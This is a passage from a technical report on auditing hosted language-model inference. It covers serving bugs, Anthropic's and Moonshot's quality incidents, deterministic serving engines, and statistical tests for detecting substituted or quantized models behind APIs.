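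vLLM 0.8.5, an old release, ignored four kinds of rule, including lists of banned words and lists of allowed tokens, when it checked guessed tokens during speculative decoding. A banned word could get through only when speculation was on, so an operator who tested the ban without speculation would have had no warning. Later releases either fixed these combinations of rules and speculation or refuse to run them. Most of the experiments used tiny random models, so they show that these bugs exist but not how often users meet them.

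### Three faults at Anthropic

In August 2025 users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three overlapping faults in the company's infrastructure, which serves Claude on Amazon Trainium chips, Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs.

The earliest was a routing error that, from August 5, sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming version with a million-token context window. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 sent more short requests to those servers, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server ("sticky" routing), so some users had bad service for hours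 while others saw nothing wrong.

On August 25, Anthropic deployed a faulty setting to its TPU servers. An optimization then occasionally assigned high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. English answers could contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. The fault affected two Opus models for about three days and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

#### The missing top token

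The third fault took the longest to explain. In December 2024, engineers had noticed that the TPU servers occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature 0. The model computed probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler had moved some operations to 32 bits, so different steps could rank different tokens highest. The engineers added a workaround.

In late August 2025, engineers fixed the precision mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a different bug. To save time, the servers used an approximate "top-k" operation to find the most likely tokens. It was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely ones, but a compiler fault sometimes made it return completely wrong results. This happened only at certain batch sizes and with certain model configurations. Whether the bug appeared also depended on which operations ran before it and whether debugging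 tools were on.

This kind of fault is worse than the rounding differences described above, which change a choice only when two tokens nearly tie. Suppose a model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 97%. If the sampler drops that token, it has to choose among the tokens that share the remaining 3%, so the answer begins some other way. Anthropic hasn't reported that the fault removed any refusals. It confirmed the fault for Haiku 3.5 and thinks it may have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

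#### Why the tests missed them

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, checks some answers by hand, and releases changes first to a small "canary" group. The company says its evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. It also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

The routing error was hard to catch with an average score. If the success rate on misrouted requests had been 20 percentage points lower, misrouting 0.8% of requests would have lowered the overall score by 0.16 points, and misrouting 16% would have lowered it by 3.2 points. At the 0.8% rate, a canary test with 500 requests would have included about four misrouted ones. Canaries also compare a new release with the current one, so they can miss a fault that both share. The load-balancing change was harmful only because the routing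 error already existed.

Each fault affected different platforms at different rates, and the resulting mix of symptoms made the causes harder to find. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

Anthropic corrected the routing, rolled back the TPU setting and added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. It replaced the approximate top-k with an exact one, which was only slightly slower by then. It developed evaluations that better separate working from broken implementations, and promised to run quality tests continuously on production systems and build better tools for investigating user reports. Switching to exact top-k can change which unlikely tokens the sampler includes, so even a repair belongs in the release record.

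### The April 2026 report on Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes another decline in quality. This time, all three causes were in products built on top of the API and the inference layer, which were unaffected.

On March 4 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten waiting times. On March 26 it made a change to cut costs, which was supposed to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug made it delete old reasoning on every later turn, so Claude repeatedly lost the reasons for its earlier actions. On April 16 Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more detail. By April 20 it had reversed the first and last changes and fixed the bug.

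An auditor who tests only the API can get perfect results while the product's users get a worse model, so the serving configuration has to include default settings, the handling of conversation history and every line of the system prompt. Tests of the system prompt before release found no loss. Engineers found a 3% drop on one evaluation only later, when they removed lines one at a time and used a broader set of evaluations.

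The history bug also got past code reviews, automated tests and employees' own use. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated experiment hid it in most sessions where staff might have seen it. Anthropic now plans to have more employees use the exact public version, evaluate every system prompt change on each model, and run risky changes with a limited group for a while before releasing them widely.

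### Kimi K2 on other companies' servers

Developers who publish their weights face the same problems on servers they don't control. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, found that many poor benchmark results came from users and hosts choosing the wrong sampling settings. Its own API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model reasons before answering. Large differences between hosts remained, so Moonshot released the Kimi Vendor Verifier, a set of six checks it describes in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*.

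| Check | What it is meant to catch |
|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Sampling settings that the host doesn't enforce; the other tests start only after this one passes |
| OCRBench, about five minutes | A broken pipeline for images |
| MMMU Pro | Errors in preparing varied images for the model |
| AIME 2025, with very long answers | Cache bugs and quantization damage that short tests miss |
| K2VV ToolCall | Calling tools at the wrong times or with badly formed arguments |
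| SWE-Bench | Failures in complete programming tasks |

Moonshot hasn't published the code for the SWE-Bench check. The full evaluation took about 15 hours on two servers with eight Nvidia H20 chips each, or 240 chip-hours. That is practical before a major release but probably too slow to repeat after every small change. None of the six checks measures refusals, so a host could pass them all with weakened safety behaviour.

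The tool-call check compares a host's decisions with those of Moonshot's own API. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a public version with 2,000 conversations, summarizes the agreement as an F1 score,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of the host's tool calls that the official API also made, and recall is the share of the official calls that the host made too. A score of 0.73 is the rough pass mark.

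#### Broken tool calls on vLLM

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows what such a check can find. An engineer ran an earlier version of the test, with about 4,000 requests, on Kimi K2 in vLLM 0.11. Moonshot's API had made 1,286 valid tool calls and no invalid ones. The vLLM server managed 218 valid calls.

Most of the failures occurred because the end of the prompt lacked a marker for the start of the model's turn. Kimi's chat template needs an option to add this marker. For security, vLLM passes on only the options that a template function names explicitly, and this one wasn't named, so vLLM dropped it without an error message. The model then continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering. The engineer found the cause by building the prompt outside vLLM and sending the finished text straight to the model, which fixed most of the failures.

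Two smaller faults remained. When an earlier message was empty, vLLM converted it into a list, which the template inserted into the prompt as code. vLLM also discarded valid tool calls if their identifiers lacked a prefix. The model sometimes omitted the prefix when the conversation contained identifiers from other systems, which Moonshot's API rewrites before they reach the model.

After the repairs, the number of valid calls rose to 1,007 according to the article's table, or 971 according to its text. The table still lists 318 invalid calls. Some of these were calls to tools that appeared in the conversation's history but weren't available in the current request. Moonshot's API prevents this with an "Enforcer", which blocks any token that would call an unavailable tool, but vLLM had no equivalent.

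So the official API's perfect record partly reflected software that doesn't come with the weights. If an agent was approved based on tests through that API, the approval may not hold for the same weights served elsewhere. The headline F1 score could also miss this problem, since the repaired server scored 0.84, above 0.73, although 24% of its tool calls were invalid.

### Tests for the code around the model

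Prompt construction is the easiest part to test because the server's output should match the reference exactly. The auditor prepares a few dozen conversations that include empty messages, earlier tool calls, several languages and a system prompt. The developer's reference code and the server each convert them to token IDs, and any difference is a fault or an undocumented change. The auditor should also send requests with missing or forbidden settings and check the server's log for the temperature, top-p and reasoning effort the server used.

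The sampler needs unit tests that feed it fixed probabilities and count the tokens it returns. With the two-token example and 10,000 draws, the standard error is about half a percentage point, so the test would easily catch the shortcut that gives 72% instead of 60%. Another test should confirm that the most probable token always survives top-k and top-p, at every batch size and on every type of chip the service uses. The compiler fault at Anthropic could change when debugging tools were on, so the tests have to run on the same compiled code as production.

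With speculation on, the auditor should repeat the sampler tests for every rule the service applies, such as banned words. The auditor also needs confirmation from the server that it proposed draft tokens during the test. In one configuration tested by Ding and colleagues, the server proposed none, so they called the result inconclusive, although a simple comparison would have looked like a pass. A run at temperature 0 in 32-bit precision, with several requests per batch, then helps distinguish bugs from rounding errors.

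Each route needs its own canary test. The auditor sends the same prompts to every combination of chip type, server group and context setting, and compares each one with the reference deployment separately. The sample release record above has 12 copies of the model, so one broken copy would lower the average by only a twelfth of its own drop.

Production tests have to continue after release, through the same entry point that customers use. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, a test needs about 375 requests, by the rule of three, for a 95% chance of catching at least one. A misrouted request may still get a good answer, so the destination log is a better way to detect misrouting than the response text, and an operator can check it for all traffic without reading any conversations. Per-route counts of unexpected characters, invalid tool calls and refusals can reveal faults that the log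 doesn't show. Operators should plot these counts and user complaints against the times of all recent changes, including routine ones such as load balancing.

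## Reproducibility tests and deterministic serving

Suppose a customer complains about an answer that the 70-billion-parameter assistant gave last week. The simplest way to investigate would be to reproduce the answer by resending the request, then change one setting at a time to find the cause. Ordinary servers can't reliably reproduce an answer. How much that matters depends on how closely the second run has to match the first.

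### Levels of reproducibility

The strictest level of reproducibility is identical logits, meaning both runs give every possible token exactly the same score at every position. Identical logits produce identical tokens if the sampler uses the same random numbers. Identical tokens are a weaker requirement, because most small changes in the logits don't change the chosen token. The next level down is the same output distribution, in which every possible answer keeps its probability but a given request may get a different answer. Standard speculative decoding is meant to reach this level. The weakest level is the same evaluation score, within its confidence interval.

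A service can pass at the weakest level and fail at the stronger ones. In *DETENT*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) sent 1,319 school mathematics problems to a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model under three different loads. They used greedy decoding on SGLang, an open-source engine similar to vLLM, with its standard settings. The response text changed with the load on 790 problems, and the final answer changed on 33. Accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%.

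Replaying an old request at any of the four levels requires the original snapshot, so even a deterministic server can't do it once the provider has retired that snapshot. For identical logits or tokens, the operator usually also has to keep the old engine version and a machine with the same type of chip.

#### Why a seed isn't enough

Setting a seed or temperature 0 does not guarantee identical logits or tokens. Both settings take effect after the model has computed the logits, and the batch may have changed the rounding in that computation.

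In the near-tied refusal from the batching section, the chance of the response starting with "I" at temperature 1 was 50.7% when the request ran alone and 49.8% in a batch. If the sampler picks "I" whenever its random number is below that chance, and the seed produces 0.500, then the same seed gives a refusal when the request runs alone and a harmful answer in the batch.

A seed can also fail to reproduce an output if the server assigns random numbers by batch position, because a request that moves to another position gets different numbers. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode that accepts a separate seed for each request. But when Xin and colleagues tested seeded sampling in that mode, results changed in all 20 tests where a neighbouring request used greedy decoding or top-p. Results stayed the same when every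 request used plain temperature sampling.

### A replay test

The auditor sends one request many times and changes one condition at a time.

| Condition | What the auditor does | What a mismatch suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | Sends the request ten times to an idle server, with prefix caching off | A kernel that gives varying results even for identical input |
| Load | Repeats it in quiet, normal and peak traffic | Kernels that depend on the batch size |
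| Companions | Keeps the batch size fixed, swaps short neighbours for long ones and shuffles the order | Dependence on the neighbours' lengths or on the position in the batch |
| Chunked prefill | Turns it off, then on with several chunk sizes | Different grouping of the additions in attention |
| Cache | Compares a miss with a partial and a full hit | Different arithmetic after a hit, or a wrong cache entry |
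| Restart | Restarts the server and repeats the request | Software that chose a different kernel at start-up |
| Tensor parallelism | Uses other numbers of chips | A different order of addition between chips |
| Hardware | Uses other types of chip | Different kernels or circuits |

A service that always runs on the same type and number of chips doesn't need to pass the last two tests. They show the auditor which replacement machines could still replay an old request.

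The first test has to send the request alone, because any variation there makes the later comparisons hard to interpret. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran one prompt repeatedly through Qwen3-8B on an H100 GPU, with a batch size of one and greedy decoding, and got two or three different texts. The variation disappeared when they disabled the attention code from cuDNN, an Nvidia software library.

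Inference engines often change their method at particular prompt lengths, so Qin and colleagues chose lengths close to batching, chunking and attention-window limits. They also compared generating an answer one token at a time with processing it all at once, which the server does on the next turn of an ordinary chat if it has dropped the answer's cache entries. With one of its attention backends (the software that computes attention), SGLang's deterministic mode passed every batch and chunk comparison on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but it matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between one-at-a-time and all-at-once processing.

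Comparing logits reveals problems much sooner than comparing text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests alone and then again under load. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, so a test with short answers would have missed most of the failures. Xin and colleagues compared the exact log probabilities of the first 16 tokens across 26 combinations of neighbouring requests, batch position and cache state. With Llama 3.1 70B, standard SGLang failed 9 of the 26, and standard vLLM failed 19 of the 24 that applied to it. Even if a server passes every comparison, the auditor can only put an upper bound on its failure rate, using the rule of three.

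#### Logging the first difference

For each mismatch, the auditor should log the position of the first token that differs, the two competing tokens, and their logits in both runs. Later differences provide little information.

In one comparison by Qi and colleagues, the outputs of two runs diverged at step 280. A logit was 24.625 in one run and 24.5 in the other, which reversed the order of the top two tokens. These are adjacent values in BF16, so the difference was the smallest possible at that size and almost certainly came from rounding.

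Rounding is unlikely to explain a large logit gap between the two runs' tokens. If one run's token leads by 5 logits, it is about 150 times as likely in that run as the other run's token. The auditor should then check that both runs had the same prompt, weights and cache entries. The positions where outputs diverge can also help identify the cause. If many requests diverge just after a chunk boundary, for example, the auditor should look at chunked prefill first.

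### What to store for a later replay

The sample release record already covers the weights, template, engine, driver and number of chips. Hatta adds compiler versions, the GPU's exact architecture and the connections between chips to the list of things that can affect a model's behaviour. For each request, the operator also has to store:

- the token numbers that went into the model, because the chat template may have inserted that day's date
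- any images and the identity of any fine-tuned adapter
- the sampling settings, the seed and the sampler's starting state
- the release and the machine that answered
- the output tokens, and the top two logits at each position
- any settings that fix the order of addition, such as a padded batch size
- for an ordinary server, the make-up of every batch, the chunk sizes and the length of the cached prefix.

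The last item is very hard to supply, because the other requests in the batch can change on every pass through the model. Their lengths and positions are often enough to reproduce the rounding, so the operator may not have to keep other users' text. But the text is needed if it affects the calculation, as it can with expert capacity limits. A deterministic server is valuable to an auditor in large part because it removes the need for this item.

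Full logits take up too much space to keep routinely. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and 16-bit numbers, a 500-token answer would need 128 megabytes. Storing a 32-byte digest for each position instead takes only 16 kilobytes. The digests show whether a replay matches exactly, but not how far off it is, so the top two logits are worth keeping as well.

Some comparisons need only the stored tokens. *AgentReplay* (2026) compares the speed of serving systems by replaying recorded agent runs token by token, so the systems do the same work even if their logits differ.

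### Engineering routes

A deterministic server has to add the numbers for each token in the same order every time. Engineers can change the kernels, control the batches that the kernels receive, or check the tokens afterwards.

#### Batch-invariant kernels

Batch-invariant kernels are slower than standard ones because no single order of addition is fast for both small and large batches. In a test by Gond and colleagues, a batch-invariant matrix multiplication kernel reached 194 trillion operations per second, while the standard one reached 527 trillion. In September 2025, LMSYS reported an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang's deterministic mode, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines' original version.

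These modes don't work for every model. In November 2026, vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still described the feature as a beta and listed the models that its developers had tested. Qin and colleagues found no mismatches with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which is on the list. With one attention backend, the outputs of Gemma 3 4B, which is not listed, matched in 193 of 296 batch comparisons and in none of the 90 chunk-size comparisons.

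Part of the cause is that some of Gemma's layers attend only to a window of recent tokens. The attention code checks the length of the longest request in the batch to determine whether it has to apply that window. A single long request can therefore change which kernel is used for a short request in the same batch.

Prefix caching needs a separate check. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists the FlashInfer attention backend as supporting deterministic mode, but not as supporting prefix reuse in that mode.

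#### Trees for different numbers of chips

Zhang and colleagues, who had found that batch-invariant kernels alone don't give the same result on different numbers of chips, solved this in November 2025 by adding numbers in a fixed tree. For eight numbers, the order is

((a + b) + (c + d)) + ((e + f) + (g + h)).

Two chips can each take half of the tree, and four chips can each take one pair, without changing which numbers are added together. With these kernels and the batch-invariant ones, all 12 combinations of chip count and batch size produced identical text for each problem.

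This would help an operator who evaluates a model on eight chips and serves it on two. Without it, changing only the number of chips moved accuracy by over 4 points on a 30-problem mathematics benchmark, though that is little more than one problem. The kernels don't yet support quantized formats, so they wouldn't work for the 4-bit example.

#### Checking tokens and rolling back

Batch-invariant modes apply to every request in the batch. Gond and colleagues measured SGLang's throughput on 11 simultaneous requests, one of which needed a deterministic answer. In standard mode, the server produced 931 tokens per second. Deterministic mode slowed all 11 requests and cut total throughput by 56%, to about 415 tokens per second.

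An alternative, LLM-42 (January 2026), works like speculative decoding. The server first generates several tokens in the normal way, for example 32. It then checks them by running the model over them again in a batch of fixed shape, so the rounding is the same every time. If the two versions agree, the server releases the tokens. If they first disagree at token 20, it keeps the first 19, takes the twentieth from the check and continues from there. It also replaces the cache entries with those from the check, since small errors in them could affect later tokens.

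Only requests marked as deterministic go through this check. In the 11-request test, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, almost as many as standard mode.

LLM-42 looks less attractive when most requests need determinism. Its developers found that it beat SGLang's deterministic mode in all but one offline test even when every request needed checking, but *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found it slower than batch-invariant kernels in that situation. LLM-42 discarded 18% of the tokens it generated with Qwen3-8B and 45% with a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, perhaps because tiny differences sent tokens to different experts.

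SGLang's deterministic mode has also improved. Xin and colleagues measured it at 1.76 times the speed of the older version that LLM-42 is based on, so the 56% drop probably overstates the current slowdown. As published, LLM-42 also can't reuse cached prefixes between turns, which is a serious drawback for long conversations.

#### Padding the batch

Many standard kernels give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. CoRun, a system Zhao and colleagues published in August 2026, relies on this property. It processes each prompt alone, then pads every decoding batch with dummy entries to a fixed size, such as 256. It also turns off one attention optimization during decoding and ties random numbers to requests.

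Padding works best on a busy server, where real requests fill most of the slots. With only one active request, CoRun was slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode once the padded size exceeded 64. The published test of CoRun's determinism used only 32 prompts per model and at most eight tokens per answer. It compared log probabilities exactly, which makes it more sensitive than a text comparison of that length, but it can't rule out problems in long answers.

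Qi and colleagues process prompts together in a shared batch, giving each a row of fixed width so that the lengths of the other prompts don't change the shape of the calculation. For the same amount of work, this was about 2.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode.

#### Proving that the engine is deterministic

Tests can cover only some of the possible batches and cache states. In September 2026, Qin and colleagues published Vosti, an engine with a computer-checked proof that scheduling, chunking and cache reuse don't change the logits. The engine has about 14,000 lines of code, and its proof about 65,000. A separate program checks the kernels. In tests, Vosti matched in all 5,488 comparisons on seven Llama and Gemma models, including Gemma 3 4B.

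The proof assumes that the compiler and the GPU work as expected, and it applies to one fixed configuration. The engine currently supports only a single GPU and no mixture-of-experts models, which rules out most large commercial services.

#### Fixing the choice of kernel

Detent, published by Xin and colleagues in November 2026, keeps many of the fast kernels. These kernels often give results that don't depend on the batch, as long as the engine always uses the same kernel with the same settings. But standard engines choose the kernel and its settings according to the current batch. Detent finds a small set of values that control this choice and fixes them before the service starts. It needed six values for Llama 3.1 70B and nine for the Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model. Tuning them for a particular workload took about 10 to 20 minutes.

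The best values depend on the traffic. The Qwen3 model took up to 4.17 times as long on lengthy documents with values tuned for chats as with values tuned for those documents. An operator whose traffic changes will want to retune, and the same request may then get a different answer. The release record therefore has to include the fixed values, and a replay has to use the values that were in place when the request was first served.

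Detent also can't make 8-bit activations deterministic if the server computes one scale for the whole batch, because a large activation value in one user's request would change the rounding in everyone else's.

#### Measured costs

The studies used different models, chips and baselines, so the figures don't provide a ranking.

| Approach | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang | Each engine's standard mode | 1.67–10.3 times the latency per output token |
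| Tree-based and batch-invariant kernels together | Standard mode | 22–63% extra latency |
| LLM-42, one deterministic request in 11 | Standard mode | 2% fewer tokens per second |
| CoRun | vLLM's batch-invariant mode | 15–324% more throughput |
| Vosti | vLLM's batch-invariant mode | 1.36–3.19 times the decoding throughput, but slower than SGLang's deterministic mode |
| Detent | Each engine's standard mode | 1.04–1.17 times the latency per output token |

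The top and bottom rows are directly comparable because they come from the same tests by Xin and colleagues. The largest gaps arose when requests came in faster than the older modes could handle, so the queue kept growing. In two such cases, the researchers reduced the load to a level each system could sustain, and the older modes still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent.

### When exact replay is worth the cost

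The weakest level of reproducibility is enough for measuring average quality. Exact replay is more useful for finding software faults, because any difference in output after an engine upgrade must then come from the upgrade. Exact replay also matters for agents, because their outputs are actions. Qi and colleagues found that changing the batch shape altered the function call for 2 of 188 requests.

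Deterministic serving can also help training. In reinforcement learning, a serving engine often generates the answers while separate software updates the model, and rounding differences between the two can disrupt training. Xin and colleagues tested a training recipe already known to fail. With standard serving, the model's score on a mathematics competition fell from 29.2% to 8.5%. With Detent and matching training software, training stayed stable.

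The main difficulty for a live service is that nobody knows in advance which answers people will dispute. An operator can choose deterministic serving for some requests, such as evaluations or requests from agents that spend money. But if an ordinary server produced the disputed answer, a deterministic server may not reproduce it.

Suppose 2% of requests need determinism and it triples their cost. Serving only those requests deterministically raises the total bill by 4%. If deterministic serving instead added 10% to the cost of every request, using it for all of them would raise the bill more, but the operator could replay the request behind any complaint. The second option seems worth paying for if individual answers can do serious harm, and hard to justify for a low-stakes service such as one that writes birthday poems.

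Many disputes can be resolved without an exact replay. A log can show what the model wrote. To estimate how often the model gives such an answer, a hundred new samples from the same release are more informative than one exact replay.

#### Consistently wrong answers

A deterministic server can give the same wrong answer every time. Qin and colleagues give the extreme example of an engine that returns zero for every logit and always chooses the same token, which meets their definition of determinism. The badly compressed Ollama models described earlier are a more realistic case, since their failures were also reproducible.

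Determinism can also hide how close a model is to failing. If a refusal and a harmful answer are nearly tied, a deterministic server at temperature 0 gives every user the same one. The model may refuse a hundred times during testing, then answer every time after an engine upgrade. Repeating the prompt on the old version would not reveal this risk, but measuring the gap between the top two logits would. For safety tests, the auditor should therefore log that gap and run tests with new prompts, new wordings and, at higher temperatures, new seeds.

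## Checking a hosted model from outside or by replay

Customers can't inspect a hosted model's files, but they can send requests and compare the answers with those of a trusted copy. If the model's weights are open, the auditor can run that copy. For a closed model, the only trusted source is usually the developer's own API. The auditor can compare a reseller's answers with the developer's, or this month's answers with last month's, but has no independent reference for checking the developer.

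Some of the methods below need only the text of the answers. Others give stronger evidence but need the weights, the random seed or changes to the provider's servers.

### Comparing samples of text

At temperatures above zero, even an honest service gives different answers to the same prompt, so the auditor has to compare distributions of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures whether answers from the same source resemble each other more than answers from different sources do:

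MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2·E[k(p, q)].

Here p and p′ are two reference answers to the same prompt, q and q′ are two answers from the API, and E is the average over such pairs. The similarity k depends on how many positions in the two answers have the same token.

Suppose a prompt has two possible one-word answers. The reference answers "red" 80% of the time and "blue" 20%, while the API answers "red" 60% of the time and "blue" 40%. Two reference answers match with probability 0.68, two API answers with probability 0.52, and a reference answer and an API answer with probability 0.56. The MMD is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08. It would be zero if the distributions were identical.

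An MMD estimate from a small sample is rarely exactly zero, so the auditor repeatedly mixes the answers, splits them at random into two groups and recomputes the MMD. If the original value is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the auditor reports a difference.

In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical change about three times in four. The changes included 4-bit weights, 8-bit weights and watermarks (statistical marks hidden in the text).

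In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that served Meta's Llama models. Eleven deviated from both the 16-bit and 32-bit versions of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

The test doesn't identify the cause of a deviation. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Its answers also seemed to vary less than the reference's, which a lower temperature could explain. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, had disclosed that it used quantization, yet all of its endpoints passed. Either those endpoints ran at full precision or the test missed the difference.

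The rank-based uniformity test needs only one API answer per prompt, so the auditor can spread the budget over many ordinary prompts. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) generate 100 answers to each prompt with a local copy of the model. They score each answer, including the API's, by how far down the local model's ranking its tokens are, then compare the API's score with the other 100. If the API's score is higher than 73 of them, its rank is 0.73. The ranks from many prompts spread evenly between 0 and 1 when the API serves the same model. They cluster near 1 if it serves a model that more often picks tokens the local model ranks low.

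Zhu and colleagues used 100 prompts per audit and varied the share of requests answered by a quantized model from 0% to 100%. Averaged over that range, the rank test's power to detect 4-bit versions of three small models was 0.39 to 0.64, and the MMD test's power was 0.21 to 0.63 with the same number of API calls. For 8-bit versions, neither test's power exceeded 0.16.

Harmless differences can also trigger these tests. One Mistral endpoint failed the MMD test in every trial because the API dropped the space at the start of each answer. Restoring the space lowered the rejection rate to 21%. When the researchers ran unmodified copies of two models on a different Nvidia GPU, the MMD test rejected them in about 14% of trials instead of the intended 5%.

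### One-word answers and random numbers

Language models favour certain numbers when asked to choose one at random, and the favourites differ between models. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked models for a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53.

Bruckner's full test, published in July 2026, has ten such questions, including a colour, a city and a coin flip, each asked in four languages, for 40 combinations. The auditor collects about 15 one-word answers for each combination and measures how far their distribution is from a trusted endpoint's. Across 165 models, the equal error rate was 7.3%, meaning that at the chosen threshold the test rejects 7.3% of genuine models and accepts 7.3% of impostors. With 16 combinations (240 queries) the error rate was 9.5%, and with eight (about 120 queries)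 it was 10.6%. Collecting the data cost 21 cents per model.

An error rate of 7.3% is too high to justify accusing a provider. If 5 of 100 endpoints serve the wrong model, the test will catch four or five of them and also flag about seven that serve the right one. The substitutes in this experiment were different models, and Bruckner gives no separate error rate for 4-bit versions of the same model, which should be harder to detect.

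The same model can also differ between providers. In 10 of 34 cases, two providers' versions of a model were farther apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Bruckner notes that updated weights, permitted quantization or caching could explain these differences.

#### When only some requests go to another model

A service might send only a fraction of its requests to a cheaper model, so most answers would look normal. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, July 2026) presents IRIS, a method designed for this case. IRIS requests random numbers or strings and uses a classifier to score how untypical each answer is of the claimed model. An answer that scores above a preset threshold is called a "tell".

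The number of queries depends on three quantities:

- ε is the fraction of requests that go to the substitute
- q is the probability that an answer from the substitute is a tell
- δ is the chance of missing the substitute that the auditor is willing to accept.

Each query then produces a tell with probability at least εq. The chance of seeing none in m queries is at most (1 − εq)^m, which is no more than e^(−εqm). Setting this last expression equal to δ gives

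m = ln(1/δ)/(εq).

Suppose 10% of requests go to the substitute and 60% of its answers reveal the substitution. An auditor who accepts a 5% chance of missing it needs m = 3.0/(0.1 × 0.6) = 50 queries. If only 1% of requests go to the substitute, the auditor needs 500.

The formula assumes that honest answers are almost never tells. If an honest answer is a tell with probability α₁, the chance of a false alarm in m queries is at most m·α₁. To keep that bound at or below 5% over 50 queries, α₁ must be at most 0.1%. By the rule of three, confirming such a low rate takes about 3,000 honest answers without a tell, so preparing the audit takes far more queries than running it.

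If honest answers are also often tells, the auditor has to detect a small rise in a rate that is already above zero. The query budget then grows with 1/ε², so reducing ε from 10% to 1% multiplies the budget by 100 instead of 10. The rise also gives an estimate of ε. Suppose 2% of honest answers and 62% of the substitute's answers are tells. If 20% of the endpoint's answers are tells, the substitute is handling about (20 − 2)/(62 − 2) = 30% of requests.

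Zhang and colleagues built simulated services from the real answers of 17 models. With 80 queries and 30% of requests diverted, IRIS had an average power of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. The average power covers 218 of the 272 model pairs, because the other 54, which included close relatives, were too similar for a reliable test. A 4-bit version is a very close relative of the original, so the result for different models is weak evidence of whether IRIS can detect one.

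In a live test, IRIS told the two providers apart in 14 of 15 pairs that offered the same open-weight model. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to real differences in quantization and kernels. If so, the test can flag ordinary serving choices as well as a substituted model.

### The limits of text alone

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested several text-based methods on quantized models. Classifiers that recognize a model's writing style can be about 98% accurate at telling different models apart, but they were right only about half the time when telling 8-bit versions from the originals, no better than guessing. Asking a model to identify itself usually revealed its family and developer, but not its size or precision.

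The MMD test also did worse than in the original paper. Its power stayed below 0.2 for quantized versions of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It initially did better on 70-billion-parameter Llama models, but when the 8-bit version answered only 20% of requests, the test flagged the service about as often as it would an honest one. The two papers tested different mixes of changes, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but Zhu and colleagues' results support the more pessimistic view of 8-bit detection.

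Some APIs also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which give stronger evidence than the text. According to Cai and colleagues, in March 2025 OpenAI returned probabilities for the top 20 tokens and Anthropic returned none.

A dishonest provider could also try to recognize test requests and treat them differently, so they should resemble ordinary traffic. Even then, a pass based on text alone is weak evidence if the auditor doesn't trust the provider.

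### Substitution and authorized change

Substitution means serving a different model, or an altered version that the provider has no permission to use. An authorized change stays within what the customer or the release record allows, such as a new system prompt or a listed 8-bit version. Both change the distribution of answers, so a test that only detects a difference can't tell them apart.

In November, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed in *CertClaim* how serious this problem is for coding agents, where the provider controls many of the settings. They ran an honest service with Qwen3.5-27B in nine permitted configurations that differed in reasoning mode, system prompt, precision and other settings. Each of the six published methods they tried falsely accused the service in at least one configuration. When reasoning was off, the MMD test, the rank test and IRIS rejected the service in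 every audit.

Collecting more data increases false alarms when an audit has only one reference configuration, because a larger test is better at detecting any difference from it. In Lu and colleagues' own measurements, when honest services were compared with only the default configuration, the average false-alarm rate rose from 23.7% to 37.0% as the audit became four times as large.

A looser threshold doesn't solve the problem either. Three of the permitted configurations moved the agent's behaviour farther from the default than three altered versions of the weights did, one of which had the model's refusals removed. Any threshold loose enough to accept every permitted configuration would also have accepted the model without refusals.

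CertClaim uses a "deployment contract", a list of every configuration the provider may use. The auditor runs coding tasks through the genuine model in each configuration, then compares the suspect service with all of them. The test rejects the claim only if it rejects every listed configuration at the 5% level.

A single configuration also has to explain all the evidence. Suppose the agent's working habits fit only configuration A, and its random numbers fit only configuration B. No permitted service would produce both, so CertClaim rejects the combination, even though a permitted service could produce either one alone.

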